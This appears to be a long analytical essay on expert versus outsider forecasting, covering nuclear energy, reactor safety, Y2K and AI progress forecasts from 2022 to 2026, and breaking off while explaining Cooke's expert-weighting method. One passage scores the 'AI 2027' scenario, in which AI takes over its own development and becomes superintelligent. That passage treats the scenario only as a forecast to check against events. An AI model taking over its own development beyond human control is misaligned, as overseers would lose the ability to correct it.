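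Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so the pessimism about solar power does not hold for forecasts in general. Forecasts from government documents did about as well as others. None of these reviews had experts and outsiders answer the same questions. Kott and Perconti also thought it unfair to rank their forecasters, who included one writing fiction.

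### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1939

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting in Britain that hopes of getting power from the atom were "moonshine". The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported the remark in New Zealand two days later. The remark has since become a standard example of an expert who was wrong about the future.

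Rutherford had good reasons for his remark. Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing protons at them from a new accelerator. A split lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the energy of the proton that split it, but almost every proton missed. If one proton in 100 million hits, and each carries half a million electronvolts, the machine uses 50 trillion electronvolts to get 17 million back. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, calls the remark "perfectly reasonable" in this context. *Ernest Rutherford*, a page of collected quotations, traces a longer version to the *Calgary Daily Herald*. In that version, Rutherford added that the knowledge might be of practical value some day, but that "there is no indication of it yet".

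Rutherford also knew how much energy the nucleus held. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that someone might release it before people had learned to live in peace. By some accounts he privately advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on the subject. If so, he saw more risk than his public statement suggested.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London. He later recalled that it annoyed him, and that he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a street. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they do protons. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the process could keep going without an accelerator.

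Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows depends on how many neutrons from each reaction, on average, go on to cause another. If the number is 2, one reaction becomes about 10²⁴ after 80 steps, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If it is 0.9, the process dies out. A trend line would not have helped, because no gradual improvement in accelerators would have shown whether the number was above or below 1.

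Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element could sustain the reaction. He first thought of beryllium, then spent time on indium, but neither worked. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer a need to maintain the patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and withdrew his letter. By March 1939, he and others had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons.

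In September 1933 Szilard was an outsider to nuclear physics, though not to physics. He had no post and had published nothing in nuclear physics, and his best-known work was on heat and information. But he had a doctorate in physics and had taught the subject at the University of Berlin, and a year later he was publishing experiments on neutrons in *Nature*. His case is better evidence for listening to people from a neighbouring specialty than for listening to lay analysts.

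The disagreement continued after the discovery of fission. Szilard later recalled that in early 1939 Enrico Fermi, one of the best nuclear physicists alive, called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, replied that 10% is not remote if it could kill you. Fermi's estimate was defensible on the evidence he had, although he ran the first reactor less than four years later. Even a 10% chance was plenty to justify secrecy and more research, just as a modest chance of a pandemic can justify a travel restriction.

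### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

By the 1970s nuclear power stations were spreading, and the danger was a kind of accident that had not yet happened in a commercial plant. In March 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, proposed calculating the odds of such an accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* records that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the American regulator, was persuaded but wondered whether they dared attempt it yet.

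Rasmussen's team used fault trees, which break an accident into smaller failures whose frequency engineers can estimate. Suppose a valve fails once in 100 uses and its backup also fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if a shared cause, such as a fire or a confused operator, also disables both once in 1,000 uses, the combined risk is about eleven times as high. The estimate can therefore be far too low if the team overlooks a shared cause.

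The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors together, it put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people at about one in a million per year, similar to the risk from meteorites. L. Manning Muntzing, who directed regulation, had told Rasmussen in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the regulator's staff also thought the risk very low, though they found parts of the consequence calculation optimistic.

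Outside critics, among them the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), attacked the figures. The NRC then set up a review under Harold Lewis, a physicist from the University of California. The review group (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) included a scientist from the power industry's research institute and an academic critic of the study. According to the NRC's later account, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the group praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones".

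In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said his group had no reason to think the risk figures from Rasmussen's team were too high or too low, but were sure that the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". The industry's institute replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the figures could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most and were more likely too pessimistic.

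On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. It still supported wider use of the method in its announcement, but one of its managers later recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". Ten weeks later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

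The accident was substantial evidence against the 1975 figures, but it was a single event. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2.5%. At a rate ten times higher, it was about 22%. The accident therefore multiplied the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by about nine. Someone who had thought the lower rate three times as likely as the higher one should then have thought the higher rate three times as likely. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, but the changes that followed the accident make those years a poor test of the original estimate.

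The accident provided much less evidence about the figures for deaths. The containment building held, little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The accident also supported one of Rasmussen's less famous findings. His team had calculated that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Both small leaks and human error were involved at Three Mile Island. Established experts had been largely right about the sources of the danger but far too sure of the numbers. A panel that mixed insiders with critics had recognized this before the accident.

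### The year-2000 computer fault

Reactor engineers had to imagine how a failure might start, but programmers knew exactly what was wrong with the dates in their programs. To save memory, many had stored years as two digits. In 1999, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1940 as 99 − 40 = 59. A year later it would get 00 − 40 = −40. Nobody knew how many important systems contained the fault, or how far a failure in one would spread to others.

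Specialists raised the alarm about two-digit years. Robert Bemer, a computer scientist who had helped create a standard code for text, warned about them in the 1970s, with little effect. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, published an article called *Doomsday 2000* in a trade newspaper, and over the next few years companies and governments began to search their programs for the problem. Common estimates of the worldwide cost run from $300 billion to $600 billion, but they are rough, partly because many firms replaced old computers at the same time and included that spending.

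Other people made much larger predictions based on the warning. Edward Yardeni, a bank economist, put the chance of a global recession at 70%. The world economy grew strongly in 2000, so his Brier score was 0.49. His forecast depended on both recessions, on which he was an established expert, and software, on which he was an outsider.

Very little broke on 1 January 2000, but some failures got through. Thousands of British card terminals stopped working in the last days of December because they checked dates a few days ahead, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These cases show that the date fault could do harm and that years of checking had not removed all of it.

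A warning that leads to repairs can look mistaken afterwards, so the best evidence on the Y2K warnings comes from places that made few repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses and American schools did little to prepare. They also had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin has argued from such comparisons that much of the spending was unnecessary.

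This is strong evidence against the predictions of disaster. If each of these three badly prepared countries had a 50% chance of serious disruption, the chance that all three would escape it was 1 in 8. If each had a 5% chance, it was 86%, about seven times as high. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the countries used some of the same software and their outcomes were not fully independent. But the outcomes at small firms and schools are also evidence against the predictions.

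The comparison is weaker evidence on whether the repairs in banks and government offices were worthwhile. Countries that spent little often relied less on old, custom-built programs, and they benefited from corrections that American and European firms had already paid for in the software they bought. Late starters could also skip work that others had found pointless, such as replacing chips in machinery that never used the date. A bank with millions of payments to process also cannot switch to paper for a day while its computers are fixed, as a shop can when its till fails.

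Better evidence for the repairs comes from failures before 2000. Some programs failed when programmers set test systems' clocks forward to that year. Some shops had trouble years ahead of the deadline with cards that expired in 2000, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills over the problem. The fault was real, and correcting the main financial and government systems was probably sensible. The forecasts of general collapse were unsound, however, and the last part of the spending may have achieved very little. Nobody has been able to say how much of the spending was sensible, because that would require knowing what each repaired program would have done without the repair.

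### Trends, mechanisms and early feedback

These cases differ in what anyone could have known before the outcome, which seems to explain the results better than the forecasters' standing does.

| Case | Measured trend | Known mechanism | Feedback before the harm or payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar costs, 2010 | Yes, over decades | In part | Yes, new prices every year |
| Nuclear energy, 1933 | No | Only as an idea, with no known element | Not until the experiments of 1939 |
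| Reactor accidents, 1975 | No, too few accidents | Mostly | Yes, from near misses |
| Year-2000 fault | No | Yes | Yes, from tests |

Where a long trend existed, outsiders using a formula could match or beat specialists. The specialists' judgment was most useful when they had a specific reason to expect the trend to break, as with offshore wind. In the other three cases there was no trend to extrapolate, so someone had to understand the mechanism, which favoured people with technical training, including Szilard. But understanding the mechanism was not enough to predict how often it would cause harm or how far the harm would spread, and this is where Rasmussen's team and Yardeni made large errors. My explanation is tentative because it rests on a handful of well-known cases.

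Early feedback could have settled some of these disputes without anyone having to decide whom to trust, but only if it reached the right people. In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, wrote memos urging the company to warn other plants against repeating the mistake. The company had not sent the warning when the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

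## Forecasts of AI progress scored against what happened, 2022 to 2026

AI forecasts can be checked quickly and publicly because developers test each new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and publish the scores. Since 2022, two large projects have put the same questions about AI to established experts and superforecasters, and enough of the outcomes are now known to compare the two groups' accuracy.

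### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. One of the organisers' pages, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a longer account by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute reverses those numbers. The second count is probably right, because the same account reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

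By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve. For the three benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
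| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts came closer on all four, but they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. Either group would have told a government that olympiad gold was very unlikely by 2025.

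Expertise may explain little of the experts' lead. The organisers recruited them partly through groups that work on existential risk, whose staff were probably more inclined than most researchers to expect fast progress. Few of the experts specialised in AI, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament's AI experts as a small sample. Some experts were early in their careers, and eight of the 14 on biological risk were graduate students.

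Experts forecast growth in AI training spending only slightly better than superforecasters did. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Over five years, the experts' highest rate would multiply spending by 2.5, and Epoch AI's lowest rate would multiply it by 4.3. The expert figures include specialists on other risks because so few AI specialists answered.

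Across all 38 questions, the two groups tied. Individuals in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile of participants.

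The climate questions are a reason to be careful about the AI result. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both fields, and were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. Perhaps they were simply more optimistic about technology, and that optimism happened to suit AI. But the solar specialists of 2010 expected too little progress, so experts are not always optimistic.

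These scores do not help a government decide whose long-range warnings to believe. Participants who did well on the 38 questions were as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who did badly. Specialists were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did little to change either side's views.

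### The expert panel that began in 2025

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, fixed several of these weaknesses. It surveys the same people every month and awards cash prizes for accuracy. Its first three rounds drew 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, made up 28% of the experts who took part but only 14% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this hardly changed the results.

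The panel also compares experts with well-informed outsiders, such as economists judging computer science, and found almost no difference. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among the four professions, and 32 (8%) showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The professional groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Superforecasters also agreed with the experts on most questions, but where they differed, they usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%.

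AI progress has already exceeded many of the panel's forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collected several of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table combines his figures with the panel's own.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
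| Score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% by December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
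| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

In summer 2025, the median expert forecast that AI would take more than five years to reach 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark, but it took little more than one. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected a score of 90% or more by then.

The programming result is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, the level the median expert had expected five years later. A reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and a 14% forecast means about two. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get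 five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the 53% that Todd gives for the end of 2025, which would be eight out of 15.

Some forecasters did well over the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey that asked people to predict AI's performance at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but it was 13 points too low on simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead, and OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. The short horizon and the recent jump may have been enough to get the pace roughly right, at least for people who followed AI closely.

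In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question for the first time, which showed how far forecasts had moved. The question used a ten-level scale of a technology's impact on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose by only 0.07. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed about half of the gap between them. They may have been better at updating, or may have read the experts' published forecasts and deferred to them.

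However, three-quarters of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. In the same round, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, with AGI defined by the panel as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Massey and Wu's participants reacted too little when signals were clear and conditions unstable. The panel may have done the same, but nobody can calculate how much its forecasts should have changed.

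The panel's best-known result is harder to interpret. The survey asked experts what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Murphy and colleagues report the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But an expert who was sure that 23% would choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" would also answer 23%, while thinking there was almost no chance of rapid progress being the majority view. A reader made a similar objection in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

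### When would AI solve a famous open problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Several groups forecast when AI would solve another.

AI researchers were furthest off. AI Impacts ran a large survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. The 2023 median was 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so another year of progress had not brought the date forward. Respondents in 2023 put even theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals 22 years away.

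In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI models, that the equations of fluid flow can break down. This solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, but wording is unlikely to account for an error of that size.

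Other forecasts were wrong by less. In October 2024, the median answer from 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, although their question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In 2025, the expert panel's median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2030, which has a Brier score of 0.64. A quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, for a score of 0.86, and calls that forecast "woefully off".

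In their written reasons, the experts differed in how much weight they gave to a claim by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Experts with high forecasts cited this more than anything else. Most of those with low forecasts did not mention it, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about the problems.

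A novice following Goldman's advice to look for bias would have trusted the mathematician, who had no commercial interest in the outcome. Hassabis had an obvious one, but he also knew about unpublished work. His timing was nearly right, since the solution came two months after his forecast window closed in July 2026, but it came from a rival company rather than the one he had predicted.

### Who was closest?

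Todd ranks company leaders as the most accurate forecasters of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He judges that they were slightly too optimistic, and that allowing six to 18 months for events they expected within six would have worked well. He ranks AI experts next, saying they expected slower progress than occurred. He places superforecasters and the public last because they expected even slower progress.

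Todd also scored his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss. He reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and two missed because he expected too little. He includes his 7% forecast for a Millennium problem, which reflects poorly on him, so he does not seem to have hidden his failures. His ranking of the leaders is the weakest part, because they rarely state probabilities and he had to judge informally what counted as a success.

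A stricter method makes the leaders look much worse. The anonymous tracker *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five prominent public predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The tracker marks a prediction wrong even if it comes true six months late, so its results could be consistent with Todd's. It also picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

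The fourth and oldest miss dates from 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks, but hospital staffing also depends on law, habit and the rest of a radiologist's job, and he was an outsider in those areas.

The boldest detailed forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, scored its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared how fast each measure had moved with the speed predicted, and estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. The result also depends on the averaging method. On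 the earlier data, treating each prediction separately instead of grouping predictions by type gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on a software-repair test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The forecasters also now think AI was speeding up AI research less than they believed when they wrote the scenario. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. If AI progressed at 65% of the predicted speed, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51 months, ending in mid-2029. At 75%, they would become 44 months.

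*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but its error was much smaller than the panel's on FrontierMath, where AI took less than a quarter of the time the median expert had forecast. One benchmark is not enough to show which forecast was better overall. But anyone who dismissed the scenario as hype in 2025 and relied on the panel's medians would have been less prepared for what AI could do in mathematics in 2026.

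Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, so his prediction remains open until 2030. One panel member explained the expected delay with a shipping analogy. A jam in the Suez Canal costs more when trade grows everywhere else, and speeding up some tasks will likewise expose thousands of bottlenecks in tasks that AI can't yet do.

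Predicting no large change is usually safe, so this success is less impressive than it would be on a question where the usual answer was wrong. It still matters for a government, because people often confuse judging what AI will soon be able to do with judging how soon this will change the economy. Those closest to the technology were better only at the first, although forecasters did underestimate how fast people would start using and paying for AI.

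### Why base rates failed

Superforecasters earned their name largely on political questions where the status quo usually holds. Starting from the base rate worked well on those questions, and predicting "no change" also beat most individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. But starting from the base rate misled superforecasters about AI capabilities, for at least three reasons.

A base rate depends on which past cases someone counts (the reference class). Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution by the end of 2030 was about 19%, almost exactly the panel's median. The experts may have reached their figure another way, but someone who expected AI to make little difference in the short run would have given a similar one.

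Hard maths tests for AI were another possible reference class. The best FrontierMath score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, and AI reached gold-medal standard at the maths olympiad between those dates. On that basis, a problem that looked out of reach might be solved within a few years, though there were decent reasons to reject the comparison. One mathematician on the panel pointed out that olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd likewise expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and new discoveries.

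But a forecaster could give weight to both classes. Suppose someone in 2025 thought there was a one-in-three chance that the AI tests were the better guide, and that in that case AI had an 80% chance of success by 2030. Their overall forecast would be ⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 19%, or about 39%. That is twice the panel's median, even though this forecaster still thought the human record was probably the better guide.

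Forecasters also doubted that a recent acceleration would last. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or return to the older one, so he often forecast something halfway between. As a hypothetical example, a measure that had been doubling every eight months starts doubling every four. Over two years, it would grow 8-fold on the old trend and 64-fold on the new one. A forecast using the growth rate halfway between them would be about 23-fold, which is wrong by a factor of nearly three whichever trend holds.

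Forecasting midway between the slower and faster trends was a reasonable response to real doubt, and one forecast that was too low doesn't prove bad judgment. Continuing to do this as evidence for the faster trend came in would be a mistake. Todd says he had stopped by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

The third reason is that low percentage scores are misleading. Todd had not fully appreciated that on a steady curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This is easier to see with odds, because scores cannot pass 100%. If a model's odds of solving a problem double with each step, its score rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. The table compares this curve with the forecast of someone who sees the first step, from about 2% to 4%, and adds two points each time.

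| Step | Odds double | Add two points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 6 | 57% | 14% |
| 8 | 84% | 18% |

The two forecasts are nearly the same for the first two steps, so early data cannot show which is right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, leading many people to expect that useful progress would take years. OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on it before the end of 2024.

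Some panel members knew that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve and still drew the wrong conclusion. One wrote that the fastest progress on FrontierMath was over and that the flat part of the curve was near. The best score at the time of the survey was 19%. Progress on an ordinary S-curve is fastest halfway up, so this forecast made sense only if AI would never score much above 38%.

### One trend counted many times

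A good objection to drawing general lessons from these forecasts is that the questions were not independent. The same few companies improved on MATH, MMLU, FrontierMath, the olympiad and the programming tests with the same methods, so someone who underestimated those methods would miss every question. Ten misses may therefore reflect only about one mistake.

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which is strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If all four reflected a single trend, the evidence would favor the experts by a factor of only about three. That would be enough to lean towards the experts on the next AI question, but hardly enough to prefer experts to superforecasters in general.

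The tournament alone does not establish that experts were biased against AI progress. Results on all three benchmarks fell in the top 44% of the range experts expected. For a calibrated forecaster, this would happen by chance about 8% of the time if the benchmarks were independent and about 44% of the time if they moved together. For superforecasters, all three results fell in the top fifth of the expected range, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the benchmarks were independent and about 20% of the time if they moved together.

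Later results make it less plausible that forecasters simply had one unlucky miss. By 2025, the panel's forecasters knew that earlier forecasts had been too low, but their new forecasts were too low again. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters also underestimated benchmark progress in a separate Metaculus AI tournament with cash prizes. The causes of these misses overlap, but people had time to learn between 2022 and 2025. Forecasters did not underestimate every aspect of AI, since forecasts for the economy held up and progress on the software-repair test was slower than predicted.

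A long run of fast progress also makes anyone who always predicts fast progress look accurate, just as a crash does for people who always predict crashes. Musk was roughly right to expect rapid gains in language models, but a panel member noted that he had promised self-driving cars for years before they worked. When some part of AI slows down, we will learn whether the optimists have judgment or only a fixed opinion by checking if they predicted the slowdown.

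The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. By 2030, AI systems may be serious competition for both groups. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting programs that summer, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant.

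## Tests of methods for combining expert and outsider judgment

Averaging forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold, and experts gave it 8.6%. A government that averaged the two would have planned on about 5% and been almost as surprised as either group.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

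Suppose an outbreak will kill 100 people, and two panels of five advisers try to estimate the number in advance.

| Panel | Estimates | Average estimate | Error of the average | Average member's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 60, 80, 100, 130, 140 | 102 | 2 | 26 |
| From one field | 20, 40, 60, 90, 100 | 62 | 38 | 38 |

In the mixed panel, some advisers guess too high and others too low, so averaging cancels most of the error. The average is closer to the true value than four of the five members' estimates. Members of the second panel disagree just as much, but every estimate is 40 lower, perhaps because they all trust the same early study. Their average is no closer to the true value than a typical member's estimate, and two of the five members are closer.

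The gain from averaging follows an exact rule:

squared error of the average = members' average squared error − members' average squared distance from their average

This gives 900 − 896 = 4 for the mixed panel and 2,340 − 896 = 1,444 for the panel from one field. On this measure, averaging is never worse than picking a member at random, and for a given level of individual error it helps more when members disagree more. But a government sees only the estimates, and since both panels have the same spread, it cannot tell from their disagreement which one has a shared error.

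Real crowds often resemble the mixed panel. Metaculus combines the forecasts on its site into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, this combined forecast has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

Recruiting a thousand more advisers from the same field would leave the second panel's average about 40 too low. Adding two outsiders who guessed 170 and 180 would bring it to 94, even though both guesses would be further off than those of four of the five experts. This is a good reason to worry about a committee like SAGE, whose modellers came largely from two institutions. However, outsiders correct a shared error only if their own errors are in the opposite direction. In April 2020 the British public underestimated deaths by even more than the experts did, so averaging the two groups would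 have made the forecast worse than the experts' alone.

### Where large crowds are biased

Blizovsky (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, reports on a *PNAS* study in which a Tel Aviv University team led by Michael Gilead compared 1,014,122 pooled forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, and covered 12 subjects over ten years. On average, they were very well calibrated. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that this was true even of early forecasts, when information was scarce.

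Crowds consistently overestimated the probability of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events in elections. A government reading market odds on a possible war should therefore suspect they are somewhat high.

The technology result seems to conflict with the record on AI, where forecasters mostly underestimated progress. This may be because many technology questions are about whether a company will release something by a certain date, and releases often slip, while AI benchmark questions are about how high a score will go. If so, correcting all technology forecasts downwards would make those on AI capabilities less accurate.

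A million forecasts are also far fewer than a million independent tests, because one election or war can settle hundreds of contracts at once.

Market odds may also be inaccurate for unlikely events. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, cites work by Page and Clemen which found that markets overprice longshots and underprice favourites. In a crisis, the outcomes that matter most are often longshots. For example, Ahart (2026), in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, reports that market odds of a declared hantavirus pandemic in 2026 fell from 19% to 5% after the first news. This one case can't show whether traders overreacted at first or reassuring evidence came in.

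### Cooke's method: testing experts before weighting them

An average gives the same weight to a well-calibrated expert and to one who is confidently wrong. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to tell them apart by testing them first, which Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe in detail. It has six steps:

1. Analysts write the target questions, which existing data cannot answer, and a set of calibration questions from the same field. They know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
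2. For every question, each expert gives a median and a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer.
3. Analysts score each expert's accuracy on the calibration questions. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.
4. They score how informative the ranges are. If the question is what share of a population has met a hazard, a range of 5% to 10% is much more informative than one of 3% to 90%.
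5. They multiply the two scores, and give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff.
6. They average the remaining experts' probabilities using these weights, then check the result on the calibration questions.

In an invented example, three experts each answer ten calibration questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the accuracy score counts only the correct answers that fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. The full method also checks how often the correct answers fall above and below the expert's medians.

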